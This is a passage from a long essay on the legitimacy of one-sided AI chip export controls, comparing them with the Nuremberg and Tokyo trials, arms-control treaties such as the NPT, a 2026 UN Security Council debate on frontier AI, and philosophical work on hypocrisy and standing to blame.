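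Both sides can be right about different years. The controls will probably delay China until about 2030, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind at least until then. After that, the United States may have less to withhold. Companies are already making smaller substitutions. When OpenAI and Anthropic cut off Moonshot's attempts to train on their models' answers, the company reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

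Denial also can't enforce a safety limit. If Huawei devoted the whole Horinger site to one training run at half its rated speed, it would pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about seven hours and California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month. A country can be 14 times short of computing power and still have far more than it needs to train a model that a cautious treaty would forbid.

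### Threatening sabotage

A state could instead threaten to wreck a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argues that a state that saw a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, first by hacking it and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try for a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat needs no surrender or custody, and it restrains both sides if both can carry it out. In the example above, it would also remove the reward for racing alone, which a promise can't do if the lead is permanent. But it is much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates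 after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a secret training run will produce. The saboteur may act after the rival has copied the finished model elsewhere, or may start a war over an ordinary product.

### Checking an agreement and leaving it

An agreement avoids these dangers, but each side has to know whether the other is keeping it. Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger gives some idea of what outsiders can learn without permission. They found the buildings, judged which were running and estimated their power. But their highest estimate of the computing power inside is about four times their lowest, and satellites can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

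Small sites would be even harder to detect. About 200 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit in four months while drawing roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket, so nobody could find them by counting cooling towers. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory, which would require sales records from both Nvidia and Huawei. China is unlikely to let inspectors see Huawei's records if Nvidia's are exempt.

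The history of arms control shows how much such checks matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares several treaties. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, had elaborate verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had broken it.

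Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power used in training. Some researchers hope that the parties could hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop the machines of a party that cheated. This would be the closest equivalent to the custody the Allies had in 1945, except that each side would have granted it voluntarily. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that nobody can stop anyone else, and concludes that the parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

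He is more interested in how such an agreement would end. None of the treaties he examined defines when its purpose would be fulfilled, and their terms for ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. He recommends that the AI agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out what would make it safe to raise the limit. If the parties can't accept its proposals by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

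A fixed end date is risky. If Arcadia and Ruritania both know that the fifth year is the last, neither has future cooperation to lose in that year, so both race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the fourth year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. The chance of an extension helps, because neither can then be sure which year is the last. Finke acknowledges the related problem that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to race.

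Finke would also let a member withdraw because of "extraordinary events" if it gave four months' notice. His main worry is that a country outside the agreement might catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave the clause out.

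His caution about exit clauses seems justified. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later nuclear treaty, before it expired. But a powerful state that can't leave legally may refuse to join, or may join and cheat, and open withdrawal at least warns the other members.

The members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke also discusses, accepted unequal limits even though none of them had surrendered. For every five tons of battleship that Britain or the United States could keep, Japan could keep three. In return, the Americans and British also scrapped ships and agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The limits held for more than a decade. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934, after the others had refused to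 grant it equality.

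## How those bound by one-sided rules see them

Japan kept to the naval limits of the 1920s, though many of its officers resented them, and withdrew when the other powers refused it equality. People can obey a rule for years without accepting it as legitimate, but their resentment may affect how long the rule lasts. Whether they should accept it is a separate question.

### German opinion on Nuremberg in 1946

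The best evidence of how a defeated population saw the trial of its leaders comes from polls by the Office of Military Government (OMGUS) in the American Zone of occupied Germany. OMGUS (1946) summarised eight surveys, each of 331 to 2,969 people, from October 1945 to August 1946. On average, 80% expected the Nazi leaders to get a fair trial and 4% did not. For a later report, OMGUS (1946) interviewed 2,983 people just after the verdicts and found that the share calling the trial fair had hardly changed. By October 1950, that share had halved.

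| When the pollsters asked | Fair | Not fair |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 to August 1946, average of eight surveys | 80% | 4% |
| October 1946, after the verdicts | 78% | 6% |
| October 1950 | 38% | 30% |

In 1946 the pollsters asked whether the defendants were getting a fair and orderly trial. Someone could say yes and still think it wrong that only Germans were on trial. The pollsters came closest to measuring that complaint when they asked an open question about the lessons of the trial. Only 6% answered in negative terms, for example that there is no justice or that only Germans get punished. The true share with such doubts was probably higher, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first.

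Still, few respondents seem to have been thinking about Allied crimes. About 70% thought people other than the defendants were guilty, but they mostly named Nazi Party members and lesser leaders. Few named a defendant they considered innocent, and those who did most often named Hess. He was later the only defendant at that trial punished solely for crimes against peace, but respondents may have named him because of his strange behaviour in court or his flight to Britain in 1941.

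Part of the approval may have come from people telling the occupying army what it wanted to hear, but the same population gave the Americans plenty of unwelcome answers. In eleven surveys from November 1945 to December 1946, an average of 47% said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In another survey, a third of respondents said that Jews should not have the same rights as other people. People willing to say such things to an American pollster could presumably also have called a trial unfair.

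The trial may have been popular partly because it blamed so few people. In the October survey, 92% rejected the idea that all Germans shared the guilt for the war, and convicting a small group of leaders fitted that view. But 51% also agreed that Germans, by supporting Hitler's government, were at least partly responsible for what it did.

### Why German opinion turned

The fall from 78% to 38% is far too large to be sampling error. *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* notes that a vocal minority had attacked the judges from the beginning, and several later developments helped spread the minority's view.

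The Americans tried doctors, judges, industrialists, generals and officials in twelve more trials at Nuremberg between 1946 and 1949. Many of the defendants belonged to professions that Germans still respected. The editors who republished the first OMGUS summary date the German complaints of victor's justice to these later trials.

Denazification, the programme that removed former Nazis from public office and important private jobs, affected far more people than the trials did. In principle, about one in four adults in the American Zone could face punishment. About half of survey respondents were satisfied with the programme in the winter of 1945–46, but only about a sixth were by January 1949. Two-thirds still thought then that it was important to hold people to account for helping the Nazis. The most common complaint was that minor party members suffered more than major ones. Support for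 accountability therefore fell much more slowly than satisfaction with how the Americans enforced it.

People affected by denazification also judged it more harshly. In one survey, 78% of former party members were dissatisfied with it, compared with 51% of people it had not affected. Most Germans had followed the first Nuremberg trial from a distance, as a trial of famous men, but under denazification they or their neighbours could lose their jobs.

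The Cold War gave Germans some bargaining power. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the Western allies wanted German soldiers to help defend Europe. That October, a group of former German officers drew up a plan for a new army and made it a condition that the Allies release soldiers convicted of war crimes. Church leaders and lawyers were already campaigning for the prisoners. In January 1951 John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, reduced most of the sentences he reviewed and freed the industrialist Alfried Krupp. This did not satisfy the critics, and in 1952 only about one in ten West Germans approved of how the Western powers were handling the war criminals.

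These causes overlapped, so they are hard to separate. Some people may also have doubted the trial all along and felt freer to say so once West Germany had its own government. Either way, the high approval of 1946 was a poor predictor of opinion four years later.

### Japan and the afterlife of Pal's dissent

Comparable figures for Japan are scarce. The occupation's censors kept criticism of the Tokyo tribunal out of the press, so the lack of public protest during the trial is weak evidence that people accepted it.

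The peace treaty that ended the occupation in April 1952 required Japan to accept the tribunal's judgments and to release the prisoners only if the governments that had convicted them agreed. A large petition campaign for their release followed, and in August 1953 the lower house of parliament passed a resolution asking for pardons. Many signers may have felt sorry for the prisoners and their families without having any view on the law of aggression. In addition, most of the prisoners were lower-ranking men whom Allied courts had convicted of ordinary war crimes.

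Pal was the best authority for critics of the Tokyo trial. He would have acquitted every defendant because he thought the victors had made new law. Japanese publishers could not print his dissent during the occupation. In 1952 the writer Masaaki Tanaka published a book based on it that argued for Japan's innocence, and Pal visited the country that autumn. The emperor decorated him in 1966. In 2005 the Yasukuni shrine in Tokyo, which honours Japan's war dead and 14 of the Tokyo defendants, put up a monument to him. In 2007 Shinzo Abe, then in his first term as prime minister, met Pal's son in Kolkata.

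Many of Pal's admirers leave out that he accepted the evidence of Japanese atrocities. His vote to acquit was useful to them even without the rest of his opinion, because it came from an Allied judge who had nothing to gain by it.

These admirers are not typical. In a 2006 poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, about 70% of respondents, and about 90% of those in their twenties, did not know what the trial had dealt with. Sixty years after the trial began, the argument over victor's justice seems to have mattered intensely to a minority but very little to most people.

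### Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay

Amodei's September essay, which called for slowing American AI and restricting China's access to chips, drew an angry response from Chinese state media within two days. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. It also argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

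The Global Times also published experts' criticisms in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to say that controlling the pace of AI development needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that an AI company gains a higher valuation and more political importance if people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations.

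Liu's argument would apply equally to a Chinese company, and American critics have said much the same about Anthropic. Xiang's complaint is more specific to China, and Amodei's own words support it. He wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. A Chinese reader can conclude from that statement alone that part of the plan is meant to hold China back. On 14 September, Trump rejected calls to slow down and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

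China's official response to the essay is less clear than some reports suggested. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented remarks by China's commerce ministry about American "technological hegemony" as an answer to the essay, but the Global Times article it cites places those remarks a few days before the essay appeared. The ministry was rejecting as groundless American accusations that Chinese companies were training their models on the output of American ones.

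Chinese officials may have wanted to keep their options open, because Xi was about to meet Trump and the two governments were preparing to discuss AI risks. A state-backed newspaper could attack an American executive's plan in an editorial without committing the government to reject it.

### The Security Council session

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting.

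The choice of speakers would not have reassured anyone who thinks a few American companies have too much influence. The four invited speakers listed in Xinhua's Chinese-language report are Altman, Amodei and Delangue, who all run American companies, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the Council, but they are not on Xinhua's list.

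The speakers at the UN meeting mostly asked for rules that would apply to everyone. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also listed the concentration of power as one of the three main threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Altman asked for international standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are.

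The governments disagreed about who should make such rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write them together within the United Nations. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and said any dialogue must proceed by consensus.

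The American position probably strengthens the charge that the rules are one-sided. The United States restricts which chips a factory in Taiwan may sell to a buyer in China, but it told the Council that it would not accept international control of AI. An American official could reply, without contradiction, that both policies are ordinary uses of sovereignty, but that is unlikely to satisfy a government whose companies can't buy the chips.

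Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said efforts to control the pace of frontier AI should not become a new form of gatekeeping. He argued that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could turn into "a strategy of technological exclusion". He said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

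The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that Dar welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race "that no one can win safely". He also wanted limits on how fast AI systems gain new capabilities, but he objected to who would set the limits and who would be bound by them. Any critic of the American position could also have made a *tu quoque* argument, since the serious incidents of 2026 that the Center on International Cooperation describes came from an American laboratory.

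Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, had a slightly different complaint. She said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes her telling the Council that they could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". At the General Assembly that month, 128 delegations mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

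Suppose the United States and China agreed to the same limit on AI training and then persuaded everyone else to adopt it. China could no longer object that the limit bound only China, but Congo could still object that it had no part in writing it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

### China's alternative forum

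China has offered these governments an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and launched a year later. Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was joining as a founding member, and called the organisation a concrete step towards developing AI "for good, and for all".

A country without a leading AI company has almost no influence over American export licences, but as a founding member of a new organisation it can help shape the rules. China also has open models to give away. The Global Times puts their downloads at more than 10 billion, and a university in Lahore can run one without asking a foreign company for an account. China is less able to offer chips, because Huawei can't make enough for Chinese developers.

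WAICO could also prove one-sided. China founded it and is much stronger in AI than a member such as Pakistan, so its rules might suit Chinese companies as much as American rules suit American ones. Dar's warning about a handful of capitals would then apply to Beijing.

Pakistan's position is also a little awkward. In a 2025 statement on military AI, Pakistan argued that initiatives outside the United Nations could not replace the UN's legitimacy and universality. Dar still wanted all AI issues handled in forums with universal participation under UN auspices, but he praised WAICO in the same speech. The two positions could be reconciled by treating WAICO as a step towards a UN arrangement, though Pakistan would probably be less willing to accept the same argument for an American-led group.

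### Experiments on fairness and hypocrisy

Speeches can't show how much unfairness affects people's choices. Experiments can test this more directly, though mostly with ordinary people making small decisions.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but in many experiments about half of players refused offers below a fifth of the total.

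In an experiment published in 1995, the psychologist Sally Blount asked students for the least they would accept out of $10 and varied how the division was chosen. They wanted about $2.90 on average when the proposer would keep the rest, about $2.10 when an outsider with no stake proposed the division, and about $1.20 when it was random. The students were willing to accept worse terms when the person who set them did not profit.

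This fits the complaint about victors' judges and Röling's wish for neutral ones, although applying it to states is an inference. A chip limit might meet less resistance in China if a neutral body proposed it than if Washington did. But government officials may not respond as students in a laboratory do, and a government can lose far more than $10 by refusing a deal.

In experiments published in 2017, the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people judged hypocrites harshly largely because condemning a wrong had implied that they behaved well themselves. People were much more forgiving of those who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes did it too. By this reasoning, a government that openly says it is holding back a rival for its own advantage may cause less offence than one that presents the same policy as a safety measure for all humanity.

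The *tu quoque* argument can influence the public even when a court would reject it. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested it on Americans in survey experiments published in 2024. Respondents were less supportive of American criticism of a foreign country after reading a reply that pointed to American misconduct. Replies about recent and similar conduct worked best, and it made little difference which country gave them. China could therefore weaken American voters' support for one-sided AI rules without persuading any official.

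The evidence on treaties gives less support to the idea that people insist on reciprocity. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied climate policy in the United States and other countries and found little sign that people's support for cutting their own country's emissions depended on other countries doing the same. AI might be different, because people who believe a rival could gain a decisive military lead have more to fear from restraining only their own side.

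### Conviction and bargaining

Governments often call a rule unfair whether they sincerely resent it or merely want better terms, so their complaints alone are poor evidence of what their leaders think. The timing of the complaints and the governments' other policies are more useful.

Pakistan had made this complaint before Amodei's essay. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, a Pakistani minister said that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Dar was therefore adapting an established position to the new debate about pacing. But Pakistan is one of China's closest partners, so its speeches are weaker evidence of what developing countries in general think than similar complaints from countries without such a tie.

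China has something to bargain for, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. It also imposes one-sided export controls on rare earths, so it can't object to such controls in principle. But it agreed to an incident channel that treats both countries alike while still opposing the chip rules. This is consistent with a government that resents unequal terms, but also with one that accepts promises when they require almost nothing of it.

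Resentment and bargaining can strengthen each other. In the ultimatum game, a player known to refuse unfair offers usually gets better ones, so even a player who would accept very little has a reason to act insulted. The German officers of 1950 may well have believed that the Allies had wronged the convicted soldiers, but they raised the issue when the Allies needed an army.

Protest can also change what people believe. When German lawyers were attacking the Nuremberg court, nearly four in five people in the American Zone thought it fair, but public opinion later moved much closer to the lawyers' view. If Chinese newspapers keep telling their readers that AI safety is an American trick, a future Chinese government that wanted to sign a fair agreement might find that agreement harder to defend at home.

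## Whether legitimacy depends on binding the authors

German approval of the Nuremberg trial fell by half within four years, although the trial was over and its record had not changed. Polls therefore can't show whether Germans should have accepted it. Some lawyers and philosophers hold that nobody owes much respect to a rule that exempts its authors. Others think that what a rule punishes or prevents can justify it even if it is one-sided.

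Two versions of a chip ban help test these views. In both, Arcadia leads in AI, warns that reckless AI development is dangerous, and forbids the sale of advanced chips to Ruritania. In the first version, Arcadia's own laboratories continue at full speed. In the second, Arcadia also publishes a limit on training and admits outside inspectors who can stop any Arcadian laboratory from exceeding it. The arguments come mostly from writing about war, punishment and treaties, so applying them to chips is an inference.

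### Equality before the law

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist in exile in the United States, helped prepare the Nuremberg trial and later became one of its sharper critics. According to García Pascual and García Sáez's *Hans Kelsen and Nuremberg*, he reviewed the American drafts in July 1945 and worried that no rule of international law made individuals answerable for a state's war. Jackson agreed that the Charter should state this responsibility expressly. In a 1947 article, Kelsen argued that the judgment would not become a precedent.

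Kelsen's reasoning was partly technical. The judges had only applied the London Agreement, and a temporary court could not bind later ones. But he also argued that a new rule becomes a precedent only if people generally consider it just. This one applied only to the vanquished, and the victors who imposed it had also made themselves "judges in their own cause". Kelsen called the agreement a *privilegium odiosum*, a special burden that the law puts on one party. Jochen von Bernstorff, in a chapter of *Philosophical Foundations of International Criminal Law* (Bergsmo and Buis, 2018), explains that this mattered so much to Kelsen because he thought formal equality distinguished law from other ways of exercising power over people.

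He still thought it more important to punish the men morally responsible for the war than to respect the ban on retroactive law. Hans Morgenthau, a former student of his and later a leading theorist of power politics, similarly thought the convicted men had been "justly condemned and punished", but that if the Germans were guilty of aggression, so were the leaders of France, Britain and Russia. Both men thought that applying the rule unequally damaged its authority over everyone else but did not invalidate the verdicts.

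Kelsen's general theory also raises a difficulty for Jackson, who had worked hard to keep the definition of the crime from being limited to the Axis. The theory defines a crime simply as conduct to which the law attaches a punishment. No court could punish an Allied leader for aggression, so on this view the Charter had not yet made aggression a crime for Allied leaders, however general its wording. This seems too strict, since later lawyers made good use of the general wording, but it's a useful warning about AI rules. If Arcadia published a limit on training and nobody could check or stop Arcadia's own laboratories, Kelsen would have had little reason to call it a limit on Arcadia.

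The second version of the chip ban therefore does better by his standard, because the inspectors make Arcadia's limit somewhat binding on Arcadia itself. It still doesn't fully meet the standard, because the ban on selling chips names Ruritania and so places a special burden on it, whatever happens in Arcadia's laboratories.

### A government that keeps its own rules

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, is often cited alongside Kelsen for the idea that law must be general, but his argument leads to a different conclusion. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including deciding every case separately without any rules, keeping the rules secret, changing them constantly, and announcing rules and then ignoring them. Fuller thought that people have a reason to obey published rules partly because the government undertakes to judge them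 by those rules. If the government breaks that commitment, their reason to obey weakens.

Fuller's condition of generality requires only that there be rules. He treated the objection to laws that single out particular people as a matter of fairness, separate from his eight conditions. An export rule that names a country can therefore pass his test. The rule is public, an exporter can find out in advance which chips it covers, and Arcadia doesn't break it by training a large model, because the rule restricts only sales.

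By Fuller's test, an openly one-sided rule can be better law than a general rule that its author breaks. Arcadia, for example, would do worse if it announced a limit for every laboratory in the world and then quietly ignored it than if it never claimed to be limiting itself. The second version of the ban carries this risk because it commits Arcadia to the limit too.

Fuller also wrote, in a passage reprinted by the blogger DBx (2021), that a government should respect the expectations it has created even where it has announced no rule. It is fair to criticize the American chip controls on this ground, because Washington has loosened them and tightened them again within a year, and buyers can hardly plan around such changes.

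### Standing to blame

A 2003 radio interview, in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians, prompted the philosopher G. A. Cohen to write about hypocrisy. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), Cohen asked who is in a position to make such a condemnation. Someone accused of a wrong can deny having done it, offer a justification, or leave the charge unanswered and challenge the critic's standing to make it.

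Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, reprints Cohen's two versions of this challenge. In the first, "Look who's talking", Shapiro asks Goldstein why he missed last night's meeting at the club, and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed two last week. In the second, "You're involved in it yourself", an officer who orders a soldier to commit a crime can't condemn him for obeying, although other people can. Each reply shows only that this critic is badly placed to complain, not that the act was acceptable. The courts have treated *tu quoque* in roughly the same way.

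Philosophers disagree about what makes a critic lose standing. Fritz and Miller, in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, hold that a person has standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if she isn't hypocritical in blaming people for breaking it. The hypocrite makes an unfair exception of herself. Todd thinks both of Cohen's challenges come down to whether the critic is really committed to the value the other person violated.

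Some people doubt that standing exists at all. An anonymous referee told Todd that a man who mistreats his partner can still rightly resent another man who does the same, and that his only fault in doing so is failing to resent himself too. Todd replied with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never blames himself for it. That colleague is already annoying, but if he then complains that you were slow to reply to him, you have a further reason to object. This seems right, though on the referee's view Arcadia should still do much the same thing, which is to apply its criticism to its own conduct.

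On any of these accounts, Arcadia can't credibly condemn Ruritania for racing while its own laboratories race. Accepting inspection changes this a good deal, because it requires a sacrifice from Arcadia and so is evidence that Arcadia cares about safety in its own laboratories as well as in Ruritania's. Ruritania might still raise Cohen's second challenge, complaining that Arcadia's companies started the race and sold Ruritania most of its early chips. Inspection can't change that history. But on Todd's view, Arcadia's past involvement wouldn't matter if Arcadia were now plainly committed to slowing down.

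The whole argument applies only to blame. The Nuremberg judges condemned people, so their governments' own conduct was bound to come up, but an official can refuse an export licence without condemning anyone. Arcadia could avoid the charge of hypocrisy by stopping its chip sales and keeping quiet about Ruritania's recklessness.

Noam Chomsky, in *Who are the global terrorists?*, uses a broader test that is harder to avoid by staying silent. He calls it a moral truism that anyone who applies a principle to antagonists must insist on applying it to himself. The result depends on which principle Arcadia acts on. If the principle is that nobody should build powerful AI at full speed, the Arcadia that is racing violates it. If it is that no state has to supply a rival with strategic goods, Arcadia can apply it consistently, provided it accepts that Ruritania may withhold rare earths. But Arcadia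 can't claim the moral credit of the first principle while acting on the second.

### Consent and like cases

Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), defined a legitimate rule as one that people believe is fair because it was made and applied by the right process. He began with states as free and equal, like the individuals in social contract theories. On that premise, only a state's consent can restrict its freedom, so a state has no duty to obey a restriction it never accepted.

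Franck thought consent could not explain all of a state's obligations. States must keep their promises, but that duty can't itself rest on a promise, since a state would need some earlier reason to keep that promise. He concluded that joining the community of states brings some basic obligations whether or not a state has expressly agreed to them. A defender of Nuremberg could argue that the ban on aggressive war was one of these obligations by 1939. That would be much harder to argue for a limit on AI training.

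Von Bernstorff points out that the Allies were exercising Germany's sovereign rights in 1945 but did not declare Germany's consent to the trial. Kelsen thought that trying a state's leaders without its consent was no improvement in international law. But such a declaration would probably have added little, because the Allies would have been both asking for consent and giving it.

Ruritania hasn't consented to the chip ban in either version, so this argument doesn't distinguish them. It also helps Arcadia. Franck quotes the international court at The Hague, which held in the 1927 *Lotus* case that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed". By that reasoning, Ruritania is free to build AI, but Arcadia is also free to keep its chips unless it has promised to sell them. The case is harder for chips made in a third country.

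Franck also listed four features that make a rule more legitimate, and two of them bear on the chip ban. The first is a clear text, which he called determinacy. A 1958 treaty gave coastal states the seabed down to 200 metres, and beyond that as far as anyone could exploit it. The limit moved outwards whenever drilling improved, so Franck thought the treaty hardly set a rule at all. Its replacement, agreed in 1982, used measured distances. The American chip rule is also very clear, because it uses a numerical score. The Shenzhen promise to keep humans "involved" in military decisions is vaguer, more like the 1958 treaty.

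The second feature is coherence, which requires a rule to treat like cases alike and to base any distinction on a principle. Two laboratories that train the same model in the same way are probably equally likely to lose control of it, wherever they are. If Arcadia denies chips to one and supplies the other, it needs a relevant difference between them to justify this.

Inspection could provide that difference. Arcadia could rewrite its ban to deny chips to any laboratory that refuses inspectors, without naming anyone. Ruritania could then buy chips on the same terms as Arcadia's own companies. If Arcadia kept the ban after Ruritania admitted the same inspectors, it would need a reason other than safety.

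### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main treaty on nuclear weapons, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), is openly unequal, and nearly every country has joined it. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

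The treaty would fail the test that Jackson set in London. Building a bomb is a breach if Japan does it but not if France does, only because of a cutoff date that is unrelated to which government is more careful or trustworthy. India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to give up its weapons to join.

In return, the treaty recognises the other states' right to peaceful nuclear technology and encourages members to share it. Each non-nuclear member also gets some assurance that its neighbours aren't building bombs. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

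Finke adds that governments accepted inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or intrusive because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable catastrophe. No international body had ever gained so much control by voluntary agreement. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, perhaps because few governments yet fear it as much.

The NPT originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members could have extended it for a fixed period, but they extended it indefinitely without a vote. The five nuclear powers agreed, among other things, to aim for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and to strengthen the treaty's five-yearly reviews. The test-ban treaty followed on time but has never come into force. By making the NPT permanent, the other members gave up their best means of pressing the five to disarm, though letting it lapse would also have released their own neighbours from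 its limits.

The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) lists 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. India objected from the start that the treaty divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and its officials later called this nuclear apartheid. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six finished bombs before joining in 1991.

North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the withdrawal one day before the required three months' notice ran out. In 2003 it declared that the last day had passed and it was free to leave. It tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal, and North Korea is still among the 191.

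### The 2026 review conference

The most recent NPT review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe the final dispute, over Iran. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

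Both countries had grounds for complaint. The atomic agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and many delegations wanted the conference to express concern about the breach. But a country that admits inspectors expects some safety in return, and other governments will have noticed that inspection did not prevent an attack by a recognised nuclear power.

The five nuclear powers also disagreed with one another. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. A Chinese official accused Washington of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament onto others. Yet Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than the countries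 without nuclear weapons.

NPT members will not hold another review until 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks that verbal support for the treaty remains strong but that governments have done too little to carry it out.

### What consent bought

The NPT is good evidence that a rule needn't bind its authors equally to be legitimate. Its non-nuclear members accepted an unequal position in exchange for promises, whereas nobody offered Germany anything for accepting the 1945 Charter. The members' consent was not always free, since Washington and Moscow put heavy pressure on their allies. But governments under pressure could still read the terms before joining, and some refused.

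It is harder to judge how much of the treaty's legitimacy depends on Article VI. Only North Korea has tried to leave, although non-nuclear states have waited more than fifty years for the promised disarmament. More might have left if they had joined mainly for that promise, so most members probably value their neighbours' restraint more than the nuclear powers' promises. But leaving is dangerous, so staying is weak evidence that a government still thinks the bargain fair.

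The chip ban compares rather poorly with the NPT. Ruritania gets no technology, no promise and no assurance about its neighbours. If Arcadia accepts inspection, Ruritania gets some assurance about Arcadia. That is more than the NPT gives non-nuclear states, since the treaty doesn't require the nuclear powers to admit inspectors. But Ruritania didn't ask for that exchange, and Arcadia can end it at will.

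A closer nuclear parallel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that formed after India's 1974 test. Its members agree which nuclear goods to withhold, and the buyers have no say. In 2008, at Washington's request, the group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT. The exemption made it much harder to describe the export rules as a neutral application of the treaty. If Washington licensed chips for a friendly country with uninspected laboratories, it would invite the same criticism.

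### Selective justice and no justice

Kelsen and Morgenthau both accepted Stimson's point that the guilty remain guilty whoever else escapes trial. That point doesn't support either chip ban, because Ruritania hasn't broken a rule by building AI. If reckless AI development is wrong even without a rule against it, then the first Arcadia is guilty too.

In *Legalism* (1964), Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, defended the Nuremberg trial as a political trial rather than as impartial law. She argued that people should judge political trials by the politics they serve. She thought this one had served decent politics because it put the evidence of Nazi atrocities on record and strengthened respect for law among Germans. She was much less impressed by the charge of aggressive war and by the Tokyo trial.

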